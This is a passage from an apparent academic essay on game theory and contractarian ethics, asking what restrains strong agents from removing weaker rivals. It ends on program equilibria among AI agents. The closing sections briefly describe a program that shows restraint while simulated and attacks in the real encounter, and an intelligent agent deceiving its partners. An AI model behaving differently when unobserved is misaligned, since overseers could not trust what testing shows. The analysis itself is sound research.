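Critics also question how much states have to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say it is not at all clear that AI could give one state lasting dominance, since that state would first have to keep the harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels. If nuclear second strikes still work, a state that falls behind in AI has less reason to risk sabotage. But a state that mistakenly believes its survival is at stake could still act, and Patell and Guest warn that it might accept a risk of nuclear war. They report wide disagreement about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

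Hendrycks and Khoja defended the pessimistic view in 2025 by arguing that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could earn that trust by showing restraint. The United States could, for example, make public commitments that would be costly to break, or design its AI systems and institutions so that it would struggle to use them to threaten another country's survival. But Patell and Guest admit that an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop pretending, and that even a sincere government might change its aims once it had overwhelming power.

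They think reassurance is more promising when rivals are unsure what they face. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give lasting dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use that dominance to destroy other states. The danger is then 12.5%. If American assurances halve only the last of these chances, the danger falls to about 6%, which might be low enough that the rival would rather live with it than risk a nuclear war.

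## Third parties, reputation and coalitions

An attacker that destroys its victim and every weapon the victim has hidden still has to live among other agents, who may refuse to deal with it or join forces against it. As an illustration, suppose A has m trading partners besides B, each worth 0.5 per round to A. By removing B for good, A gains 2 in every round, as in Table 1. But each partner has a probability q of finding out, and those who find out stop trading with A from the next round on. Restraint is then at least as good for A when

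m × q × d ≥ 4

With ten partners who each have a 50% chance of finding out, the discount factor d must be at least 0.8. With four partners or fewer, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Patience makes A more careful here because the partners will still be around in later rounds, whereas it made permanent removal more tempting when only A and B mattered.

### What the others have to know

People reward and punish each other for how they have treated others. The biologist Richard Alexander called this indirect reciprocity. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) quotes a summary of the principle: "I won't scratch your back if you won't scratch their backs".

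In their model, players meet in random pairs, and one of them can help the other. The helper loses c, and the other player gains a larger benefit b. Each player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Players help only those whose score reaches some threshold, which varies from player to player, and players who gain more leave more offspring. In one simulation, 100 players had about 2.5 meetings each per generation, so they almost never met the same partner again. The helper lost a tenth of what the other player gained. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, so they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

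Those players knew everyone's score. When instead only about ten random onlookers saw each meeting, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

A simpler version of the model, in which only a player's last action counts, gives an exact condition. Cooperation can be stable only if

q > c/b

where q is the chance that a player knows the other's image. If help costs a tenth of its value, q has to be above 10%. The players must also meet often enough for a bad name to hurt, and the average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). That is about 1.2 rounds when everyone knows everything, 3 when q is 20%, and 21 when q is 11%.

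The worst penalty these players face is losing other people's help. The result therefore applies best to a remover that needs that help, since one that can live comfortably alone has little to fear from a bad reputation.

Communities may also stop checking reputations. Nowak and Sigmund found that, with occasional mutation, their model cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. In a peaceful population, players who help everyone do as well as those who check scores, so they can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who never help can return and prosper. Cooperation lasted better when players who never help appeared often, because they kept the indiscriminate helpers from spreading. By analogy, a community that has not seen a removal for generations may be badly prepared to punish one.

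### Telling punishment from aggression

A flaw of image scoring is that a player who punishes a selfish partner by refusing to help loses a point, just as it would for refusing an innocent one. This damages the punisher's reputation, so others may refuse to help it.

Players can protect themselves by building up a reserve of good deeds. When every player saw every meeting and could take their own score into account, players using the most common strategy stopped helping once their score reached 1. When only some players saw each meeting, they kept helping until their score reached 4. A player with a score of 4 can punish others a few times without losing its good standing, but it could also use the same reserve to exploit someone.

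The alternative is to judge by standing, an idea from the economist Robert Sugden. An agent loses its good standing by harming someone in good standing, but not by harming someone who has lost it. This separates punishment from aggression, but observers must also know what the punished agent did, and perhaps what its victim had done before that. Suppose each observer has an 80% chance of seeing each event. Of those who see the punishment, one in five missed the original attack, and to them the punisher looks like an aggressor. If they punish it in turn, some onlookers will mistake them for aggressors too.

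An aggressor can falsely claim that its victim attacked first, and a permanently removed victim can't contradict it. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) says that indirect reciprocity leads to moral judgement and "ever-increasing cognitive demands", which seems right if observers have to settle disputes like these.

### When nobody knows who did it

Communities can in theory deter attacks without identifying the attacker. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori showed that agents can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what has happened to it. They do this through the threat of a contagion strategy, in which each agent shows restraint until somebody attacks it, then attacks everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so attacks eventually reach the agent that started them.

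Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, compares the spread of the attacks to that of a rumour, with the number of attackers growing exponentially until they make up a large part of the population. The threat can therefore work in a large community without agents being enormously patient. But an agent that permanently removes its victims leaves nobody to pass the attacks on, unless someone else was watching.

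It also requires agents to want to attack once peace is in doubt, as they do in Table 1, where attacking is always the best response. In Table 2, an agent that has suffered one attack but still thinks most others are peaceful does better to keep showing restraint. Wolitzky describes the same difficulty among buyers and sellers. A buyer who gets one bad product early on should expect the next seller to be honest, so he has no reason to stop buying.

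In the simplest version, a single mistake eventually leads everyone to fight. The economist Glenn Ellison fixed this by having the agents return to peace from time to time, which works if mistakes are rare enough for a community of that size. A few irrational agents do more lasting damage. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of being the kind that always attacks. There will be about 100 of these, give or take 10 or so, and if a rational agent starts attacking everyone too, the community will behave almost exactly as it would have anyway. Each rational agent therefore has little reason to hold back. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that in a large enough population this all but eliminates cooperation, however patient the agents are and however small the chance of irrationality. They reached a similar result for agents who recognise each other but rarely meet the same partner again.

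Wolitzky concludes that real communities need punishments aimed at particular people, which require a lot of information and communication. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. An agent then needs to see only the label of whoever it is dealing with.

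Reputations need to be accurate, but fear of retaliation can stop people from reporting cheats. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, and a cheated buyer might keep quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong evidence of such retaliation in 2006 and 2007. Sellers were especially likely to post a rating just after the buyer had, particularly when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. A cheat can also leave a website and return under another name, so no punishment can make him worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to treat newcomers badly at first, which discourages cheats from starting again but also penalises honest newcomers.

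### Who pays to avenge a victim?

Even witnesses who know who is guilty may prefer to leave the punishment to somebody else. Suppose a witness who punishes a remover loses 1, and the punishment makes every witness, including the punisher, safer by 0.5. Ten witnesses would gain 5 between them, but a witness who acted alone would end up 0.5 worse off, so nobody punishes the remover.

Raising the benefit to 1.5 each makes acting alone worth the cost, but each witness would still rather that another did it. If the witnesses can't coordinate and all choose at random in the same way, the chance that nobody acts rises from about 44% with two witnesses to 64% with ten, so a larger crowd makes the victim less likely to be avenged.

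People sometimes punish others at their own expense. Bowles and Gintis (2001), in *Social Capital and Community Governance*, note that a willingness to punish those who break a community's norms seems to conflict with economic theory's assumption that people are entirely self-regarding. Evidence from Kampala, Uganda, suggests that people expect such punishment and adjust to it. In an experiment that Wolitzky describes, Habyarimana and colleagues had participants decide how much money to give to someone else. Participants gave substantially more to members of their own ethnic group when recipients could see who the giver was, but treated them no better than others when recipients couldn't. The results were similar in a prisoner's dilemma in which a third party could punish. This suggests that the extra generosity came from fear of punishment rather than fondness for the group.

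That is only partly reassuring for a potential victim. The fear seems to have protected people from members of their own group but done much less to protect outsiders. The stakes were also small sums of money, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a bystander would risk being removed to punish a removal.

Miguel and Gugerty found a similar boundary in rural western Kenya. In more ethnically diverse areas, school committees put less pressure on parents who were behind on their fees and less often asked the village chief to visit them. Schools there also had less money, and wells were in worse repair.

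The simplest way to get offenders punished is to make punishment easy for those who carry it out. Refusing to trade is easier than fighting, although it still requires some sacrifice. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* adds that informal punishment shouldn't need too much information, because if it works only once many people have heard of the offence, "there may be no punishment at all".

A community can also punish those who fail to punish. Suppose the ten partners from the first illustration also trade with each other, and all of them shun anyone who keeps dealing with A. A partner that stayed loyal to A would keep one customer and lose nine, so each partner has a selfish reason to join the boycott. But everyone then has to track who trades with the outcast as well as who attacked whom, and one false accusation can cause a whole chain of innocent traders to be shunned.

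When groups are in conflict, each can police its own members, whom it can usually identify more easily than outsiders can. Fearon and Laitin studied when this keeps a quarrel between two people from becoming a fight between ethnic groups. Larger societies mostly share the cost of specialists, such as courts and police. But an agent strong enough to punish anyone could also remove anyone, so others have reason to fear the specialists.

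### The fear of being next

Third parties don't have to be public-spirited to oppose an attack if they expect to be the next victims. In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a theory of how this expectation can hold a group together. In their model, each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group can remove the others if it holds more than half of the power still present. Removal is permanent and carries no direct penalty for the removers, and the victim's power disappears with it. Agents care first about surviving, and then about getting the largest possible share of what the survivors divide in proportion to their power. They all know these rules and think ahead. Most importantly, no agent can make a binding promise to spare a partner.

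If there are only two agents, the stronger removes the weaker. With three agents of powers 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so a group needs more than 6 to remove the others. No agent has that much alone, but any two have it together.

Table 4: what follows if two of the three agents remove the third

| Pair that acts | Its power out of 12 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 removes 3 |
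| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 removes 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 removes 4 |

In every pair, the weaker partner would help cause its own removal, so it refuses, and the stronger partner can't act without it. All three survive, although none has any goodwill towards the others and none can retaliate once removed.

Agent 4 even has a reason to defend agent 3, because without agent 3 it would be alone with agent 5. Agent 5 would benefit if either of the others died in an accident, since it could then remove the survivor. Agent 5 is safe only because agent 3 doesn't dare to help agent 4.

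In general, a single agent is stable, and a larger group is stable if no smaller stable group within it holds more than half of its power. The members of a smaller stable group with that much power could remove the rest without having to fear each other afterwards.

Now a fourth agent arrives with power 10. The total rises to 22, so a group needs more than 11. The newcomer is twice as strong as anyone else, but it can't act alone. Any one partner would give it a majority, but the newcomer would be stronger than that partner and would remove it next. Even two partners wouldn't be safe. With agents 4 and 5, for instance, the newcomer would hold 10 of the remaining 19, enough to remove both. So nobody joins it. Agents 3, 4 and 5 together hold 12 of the 22 and already know they are safe with each other, so they remove the newcomer.

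Its strength makes it both a dangerous ally and a worthwhile target. With a power of 13, however, it would have held more than half of the total and removed all the others. An agent therefore goes from certain removal to complete control somewhere around 12. An agent growing towards this point has good reason to hide its growth, and the others have good reason to remove it before it gets there.

A weak newcomer can be just as disruptive. Suppose the newcomer has a power of 2 instead of 10. Agents 2, 3 and 4 now hold 9 of the 14 units of total power, and their coalition is stable because agent 4 is weaker than the other two combined. They remove agent 5, which was safe before the newcomer arrived, because each of them gets a larger share that way than in any other stable majority.

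Stability also depends on the number of agents. If their powers are nearly equal, a group of three is stable, but groups of four, five and six are not, because some three members can remove the rest and then live together. A group of seven is stable, because three members no longer have a majority and the members of a group of four, five or six could not trust each other afterwards. The economist Gordon Tullock thought that the members of a junta would eliminate each other until one man was left. In the theory described here, they may stop sooner, but only at certain sizes.

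Few real groups will match these numbers, and the theory also assumes that the stronger side always wins unharmed. If agent 5 had only a five-in-nine chance of beating agent 4 and might be damaged in the fight, it would do better to keep sharing with agent 4. Agent 4 would then have much less to fear from helping to remove agent 3. So uncertainty about who would win the next fight, which usually encourages restraint, may leave the weakest agent less safe.

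Rulers behave as if the people around them were dangerous. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, count palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's supporting coalition among the main threats to undemocratic regimes. They argue that the wish to survive explains why dictators fill jobs that need competence with loyalists rather than competent people.

A victim would be worse off if its potential attackers could trust each other. If agents 3 and 4 could make a binding promise to spare each other, they would remove agent 5. Agent 3's share would rise from a quarter to three-sevenths, and agent 4's from a third to four-sevenths. Agent 5 survives only because they can't make that promise. Agent 5 would accept a binding agreement among all three to leave each other alone, but agents 3 and 4 would do better with an agreement that left agent 5 out.

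## Agreement between rational agents, and those too weak to retaliate

When two agents can each remove the other, both can gain by agreeing not to. In Table 1, an agreement to respect each other's autonomy would save the 4 points that mutual attack wastes. Contractarian philosophers try to derive morality from agreements like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, they assume that people are mainly self-interested but are motivated to accept moral rules because others can harm them and because everyone can gain from cooperation. The agents still have to settle the terms, and an agent with better weapons may demand something in return for leaving the other alone.

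### How weapons affect the terms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. Suppose A and B can share the 6 points that peace produces however they like. If talks fail they attack each other and get 1 each, which is their disagreement point. Nash's solution is the division that maximises

(a − α)(b − β)

where a and b are what A and B get from the agreement, and α and β are what they would get without one. The two gains add up to 4 however the agents divide them, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each agent gets 1 + 2 = 3.

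Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make one agent better off without making another worse off, treats agents in identical positions identically, doesn't depend on the units used to measure each agent's payoff, and doesn't change when the agents lose an option they would not have chosen anyway.

Now suppose A builds a better weapon, so that if talks fail A still gets 1 but B gets 0. There are now 5 points to gain from agreement. A gets 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and B gets 2.5, although A has not used the weapon. In general, A's payoff is

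a = (6 + α − β)/2

so each point by which A can lower B's fallback is worth half a point to A. A weapon can improve A's terms even if it would also harm A. If using it would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0, A would get 3.25, because B has more to lose. The philosopher John Rawls described the principle behind such bargains as "to each according to his threat advantage".

These bargains also encourage agents to arm. Suppose each agent can buy the better weapon for 0.3, and that if both have it, a fight leaves both with 0. An agent that arms alone ends up with 3.2 instead of 3, and one that arms after the other has done so ends up with 2.7 instead of 2.5. Both therefore arm and end up with 2.7. They would have done better to agree on their weapons before bargaining about anything else.

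### Boundaries as a place to walk away to

Nash's solution needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail. Nash noticed in 1953 that this outcome can depend on what happened during the talks. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives the example of someone who makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation. The other person might have them arrested instead of going home, so the threat changes what both can expect if they don't reach a deal.

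Critch argues that a fallback is fixed only if something protects it, and that boundaries often do. He uses "boundary" to mean whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall or a national border. People who can't agree can each go home and live their own lives, if nobody follows them there. Norms against threats and meddling make bargaining simpler by giving each side a fallback that the other can't change.

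Suppose A and B would each get 2 by withdrawing behind their own boundaries. Peace still produces 6, so each gets 3. As long as A's weapon can't reach B behind B's boundary, it no longer affects how they divide the 6, and A has less reason to buy it.

To find the boundaries in a particular case, Critch first asks whether a physical barrier separates the agents and how strong it is. If there isn't a strong one, he asks whether a social convention protects them. If there is no convention either, he asks whether the agents would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they would be.

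One objection is that boundaries themselves reflect power. Thick walls usually belong to those with the resources to build them, and Critch notes that states redraw their borders by war. If A seized half of B's land last year, withdrawing to its own side of the new line might now get A 3 and B only 1. Bargaining from there gives A 4 and B 2, and each can truthfully say that it is only defending its own side. Conventions can be just as one-sided. In a slave society, they protect the master's house and leave the slave with no home to go to.

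The veil of ignorance would produce fairer boundaries, but a strong agent knows that it is strong, and self-interest alone doesn't seem to give it a reason to keep an agreement it would have made only in ignorance. Critch's proposal is therefore most convincing when both sides can already defend some boundary and need to agree where it is.

Boundaries can be useful even when they are imperfect. In a comment on Critch's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests that when a bargain fails and one side crosses a boundary, the two can bargain again from a tighter and less comfortable one. For example, two countries that have started fighting may still agree to spare each other's cities.

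*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* offers another reason why boundaries might last. Poker players can leave a table where cheating is tolerated for one where it isn't, so tables with enforced rules attract the players everyone wants to play with. This protects people who are free to leave, but not captives.

### Why keep the agreement?

Bargaining theory helps explain what rational agents would agree to, but the agents also need a reason to keep the agreement. The philosopher Jean Hampton raised this as a problem for Hobbes. She argued that if people fight because they are greedy and afraid, the same passions will make them break their agreement, and that if they fight because attacking is rational, it will still be rational after they have agreed to stop.

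In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier answers that rational agents would become constrained maximisers rather than straightforward ones. A straightforward maximiser chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff, so in Table 1 it always attacks. A constrained maximiser shows restraint towards anyone it expects to do the same, so long as the arrangement benefits it and is reasonably fair, and attacks everyone else. It keeps an agreement even if the other side has already done its part and could not respond to a betrayal.

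In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because this gives an agent the highest payoff it can realistically get from others disposed to behave the same way. Second, once an agent has this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

The first step works only if agents can recognise each other's dispositions. If they could do so perfectly, constrained maximisers would get 3 from each other and straightforward maximisers would get 1 from everybody. Without any such ability, a straightforward maximiser could pass as trustworthy and get 5. Gauthier thinks people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Computer programs that can inspect each other's code may come closer to perfect transparency.

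The payoffs in Table 1 show how good this judgement has to be. As an illustration, let s be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and get 3 each. Otherwise both attack and get 1. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it is fooled with probability q, which gives it 0 and the other 5. Otherwise both get 1. A constrained maximiser can then expect

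1 + 2sp − (1 − s)q

while a straightforward maximiser can expect

1 + 4sq

Being a constrained maximiser pays better when

p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2s)

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they have to recognise each other at least two and a half times as often as they are fooled for constraint to be rational. The ratio has to be at least 6.5 if only a tenth are constrained maximisers, and about 2 even if nearly everyone is. This leaves room for considerable error, but straightforward maximisers have strong reason to become better liars, and as they improve, constrained maximisers will be fooled more often.

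In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines Gauthier's model to allow for constrained maximisers who exploit each other by accident, but still finds the argument defective. He argues that it works only for a single agent joining a population that simply follows rules, not for a population in which everyone chooses rationally. The condition above supports part of his point. Suppose p is 80% and q is 20%. An agent then gains by becoming a constrained maximiser only if more than a fifth of the population already are. Nobody in a population of straightforward maximisers gains by changing first, so universal distrust is also stable, much like mutual attack in Table 2. Gauthier's argument therefore explains how trust survives better than it explains how trust begins.

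Gauthier's second step, from having a disposition to acting on it, resembles the argument he made about deterrent threats and later restricted. The step is easier to accept for agreements than for threats, because two agents that both keep an agreement end up better off than if they had never made it. The philosopher Michael Moehler objects that constrained maximisation brings moral ideas into an account of reasoning that was supposed to exclude them. In 2013, Gauthier began to describe the parties as rational cooperators, who don't leave joint gains unclaimed, instead of as constrained maximisers.

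### The proviso against bargaining from conquest

Gauthier did not want his agreement to reward conquest, so he adapted a condition from John Locke. His version forbids agents to better their own position by making anyone else worse off than if the two had never interacted. Pushing someone into a river worsens their position, but failing to pull out someone who fell in doesn't, because they would have drowned anyway. An agent may still leave others worse off if that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off itself.

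Suppose A and B would each get 2 if they lived apart. A captures B and forces it to work, which gives A 4 and B nothing. If they cooperated freely, they could produce 6 in total. If they bargain from the captivity, A gets 5 and B gets 1, so A would profit from capturing B first and negotiating afterwards. Under the proviso, they have to bargain from 2 each, and both get 3. Gauthier's own rule for dividing the gains, which minimizes the largest proportional concession any party makes, gives the same results here as Nash's.

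Gauthier defends the proviso partly by arguing that agreements that begin in coercion don't last. This is a strategic reason, because once A dismisses its guards, B gets 1 by keeping the agreement and 2 by leaving, so it leaves. But the reason depends on B being able to leave. B would probably stay and accept 1 if A could easily recapture it.

A must also be willing to make the fair agreement. Captivity gives A 4 and the fair agreement only 3, so a self-interested A keeps its captive. If B refuses to bargain on unfair terms, it gets nothing instead of 1. The proviso would serve A's interests only if A got less than 3 from captivity, perhaps because guards were expensive or B worked badly under force. Gauthier accepts that a weaker party may have to acquiesce in terms that the proviso rules out. He also concedes that his argument assumes equally rational agents, and that large differences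 in technology undermine this assumption. This concession is serious because such differences are among the most likely reasons that one agent would be able to remove another.

No one actually made the agreement, either. Ronald Dworkin, objecting to a similar argument by Rawls, said that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement at all. Gauthier defends imagining the bargain as a way for people to discover what rationality requires of them. But an agent would agree to many different things in different situations, including handing over everything it owned if someone held a gun to its head. Gauthier has to explain why this imaginary bargain rather than another should bind anyone, and his explanation seems to rely on ideals of fairness that a purely self-interested agent need not share.

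The philosopher Nicholas Southwood makes a different complaint, that contractarian morality isn't concerned enough with other people. Under it, someone who beats a stranger would have reason to feel annoyed at acting against their own interests, but not guilty. A defender can reply that Gauthier's bargain takes the stranger's interests into account, and that people who live by such agreements may come to care about each other. Still, an agent that refrains only because restraint serves its interests will keep looking for victims it can safely harm.

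### The agent that cannot hit back

Hobbes largely avoided this problem with his premise that even the weakest can kill the strongest. Without that premise, most of the strategic reasons for restraint toward a helpless victim disappear, because the victim can't retaliate now or later and has no hidden weapons.

In the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that, whatever people did to them, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all, and the creatures could own nothing without their masters' permission. He believed humans already stood in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see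 themselves as similarly superior to the native peoples of America, and had thrown off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

Gauthier reached a similar conclusion about those who can contribute nothing, accepting that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. They are excluded because the others would gain nothing by agreeing with them. Their inability to consent expressly would not be enough to exclude them, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, since nobody expressly consents to a hypothetical agreement.

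Helplessness does have one advantage, since nobody attacks a helpless agent out of fear. A therefore leaves B alone with the payoffs in Table 2, but still attacks with those in Table 1.

A can now get 5 without an agreement, and B can get nothing. If peace still produces 6, there is only 1 point to gain, which Nash's solution splits equally, so A gets 5.5 and B gets 0.5. If B were a little less useful and peace produced only 4.9, A would do better to remove B. B survives in the first case because it is useful, and its ability to suffer doesn't affect the outcome unless somebody cares about it.

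A victim can also be weak in judgement. An agent that can't tell honest partners from impostors has a high q in the detection condition, so a straightforward maximiser has less reason to reform before dealing with it. An agent much more intelligent than its partners might deceive nearly all of them.

Agreements among the strong can make matters worse for the weak. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Charles Mills argues that white people actually agreed, often implicitly, to maintain white supremacy. Carole Pateman had already described a similar agreement among men to dominate women. Contractarians can answer that such agreements are irrational, because the excluded people can contribute as much as anyone. But in the earlier example, A would have lost by freeing the useful captive, so usefulness doesn't guarantee fair terms. The excluded groups were also weak partly because the dominant groups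 kept them out of political power.

### What might still protect the weak

The chance that power will shift may protect the weak. Suppose A can gain 2 by mistreating B, and B may one day grow strong enough to do A harm worth 20 in today's terms. A 10% chance of this is enough to make A treat B decently. But the argument works only if A can't remove B permanently. If A can, doing so eliminates the risk, and B's prospects become a motive for preventive removal. A may also worry that it will one day be at the mercy of a stronger agent that has watched how A treated B. That is a better reason for restraint if the stronger agent would reward good behaviour, but it isn't clear why it would.

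The weak may also have allies who care about them. In an example based on Andrew Cohen's work, Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she recognises that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she breaks a duty to the dog as well as to Bob. Cohen argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) that contractarianism can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals, which makes it more inclusive than its critics, and Gauthier himself, sometimes suggest. Julia Tanner replies that this protection depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect dogs but not rats, and may stop protecting dogs when it becomes inconvenient. The protection also doesn't restrain an agent that doesn't need Bob's cooperation.

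Others argue that few people are useless to everyone else. The philosopher Lawrence Becker notes that many disabled people already contribute, or could do so with rehabilitation or suitable arrangements, so society benefits from helping them. For the rest, he proposes a form of insurance that would provide dignified care for anyone who needed it. But people who know they are healthy would not want to pay the same premiums as people at greater risk. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that people who depend on others can contribute by trusting them, because widespread trust makes agreements easier to enforce. This may well be true between people who live together, but a distant and powerful agent could probably do without such trust.

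Strength is also hard to judge, and an apparently helpless victim may have hidden weapons or allies. With the payoffs of Table 1, it takes a 40% chance of ruin to deter A from removing B, the same as with B's surviving forces. But if A would gain only 0.1 by mistreating B, a chance of just over 3% is enough to deter it. Uncertainty therefore discourages petty cruelty better than conquest. It also protects the weak less as the strong get better at finding out what others can do.

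Habit may offer more protection, because respecting everyone is easier than working out who can safely be harmed. Suppose that one in twenty of the agents A meets is helpless, and that A gains 2 units by harming a helpless agent. Checking everyone would then gain A an average of only 0.1 units per meeting, so general respect would be the better policy even if checking took only a little effort. Respect that began as a convenience may later become sincere. Gauthier hoped that cooperation would lead people to care about their partners, although critics have often questioned this assumption.

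But habits can include exceptions. If everyone can see at a glance which agents are weak, "respect everyone except them" is nearly as easy to follow as "respect everyone". People have applied such exceptions to animals, slaves and conquered peoples while treating their neighbours well. A habit of respect therefore best protects weak agents that are hard to tell apart from strong ones.

### An argument that does not rest on fear

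The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), that every agent must respect the freedom of every other agent, however weak. He started from what an agent must accept simply because it acts. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as worth pursuing. To pursue any purpose, they need freedom and a basic level of well-being, so they must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth concluded that they must claim a right to these goods, because denying that right would mean accepting that others may take them away.

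He then argued that the only sufficient reason an agent can give for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Strength and intelligence can't be the reason, because an agent that lost some of either would still need freedom in order to act and would still have to claim it. But every other agent can give the same reason, so anyone who claims the right must grant it to all agents or contradict themselves. If the argument works, it protects Hume's creatures as fully as anyone else, since they too have purposes. It protects beings that can suffer but can't act for purposes less well.

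The main objection is that needing freedom doesn't imply having a right to it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that an agent can refuse to claim a right without giving anyone permission to interfere, because it doesn't have to lay down rules for others. Agent A may want agent B to leave it alone, and may arm itself to make sure B does. A can recognise that B wants the same thing for the same reason, and still think that neither owes the other anything.

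The objection seems strong. Gewirth is right that A must also say about B whatever it says about itself as an agent. But if A says only that it has reason to defend its own freedom, it need only accept that B has reason to defend B's. Hobbes's frightened neighbours could all agree with that and go on fighting. B may also have no means of defending itself.

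## Binding commitments between artificial agents

Agents gain by keeping agreements only if others can tell that they will, and people can only guess at each other's dispositions. Computer programs may be able to do better, because one program can inspect another's code before acting and make its own restraint depend on what it finds. This can lead even selfish agents to show restraint when they interact only once. They do not have to reason their way to keeping the agreement, because their programs already commit them to it.

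### Restraint that depends on the other program

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in 2004. A and B each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action for the agent that submitted it. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither agent could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose A and B face the payoffs of Table 1 once, and both submit a program that shows restraint if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The programs match, so each agent gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks and A gets at most 1. The same holds for B, so neither agent has a reason to change its program. Unlike the threat of retaliation in a repeated game, this deters attacks even if removal is permanent, because B's program responds to A's code and B doesn't have to survive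 an attack first.

Commitment devices support bad arrangements too. Two programs that always attack are still in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem much like the one for repeated games. In Table 1, for example, there could be an equilibrium in which A's program attacks 60% of the time and B's never does, giving A an average of 4.2 and B only 1.2.

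Exact matching is also brittle, since an extra space in one program is enough to make both attack. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by AI. Each would rather that both fought global warming, but each does better by cleaning up its own town, whatever the other does. Because the funds have different causes, their programs probably contain different code, so matching would fail even if both were willing to cooperate.

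### Proving that the other will show restraint

A sturdier program works out what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. One version searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will show restraint towards it. It shows restraint if it finds one and attacks if it doesn't. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, no other program can exploit it.

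When two of these programs meet, A's will show restraint only if it finds a proof about B's, and B's only if it finds a proof about A's. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why both searches can succeed despite this circularity. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both programs show restraint" has a proof, both programs will find that proof and show restraint, which makes the statement true. The proof system can derive this conditional from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, so both programs find a proof and show restraint.

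Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but real programs have to stop searching at some point. Critch and his co-authors showed that the result still holds if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked the theory with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. In practice, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

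### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if A's program starts by running B's, and B's starts by running A's, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, is a program that occasionally doesn't look:

1. With probability ε, show restraint.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and copy what it does.

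Suppose ε is 1%. A's program may run a copy of B's, which may run a copy of A's, and so on, but each program has a 1% chance of showing restraint without running another. The chain ends with probability 1, after 100 runs on average. The last program shows restraint and each earlier one copies the action of the program it ran, so A and B both show restraint.

An agent whose program always attacks gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04. Attacking only some of the time doesn't help either, as long as ε is no more than 1/3. Cooper and colleagues compare the chain of simulations to a repeated game, which helps explain this limit. In effect, the simulating program plays tit-for-tat in an imaginary game where the probability of another round is 1 − ε. With the payoffs in Table 1, tit-for-tat deters a single attack only if that probability is at least 2/3.

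With three agents, each program has two others to run, so every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which limits in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that simulation without a shared list can't achieve everything that exact matching can.

Simulation works on opaque programs, but only if they can't tell a simulation from the real encounter. A program that could tell the difference might show restraint in every simulation and then attack in the real encounter.

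### What an agent cannot easily show

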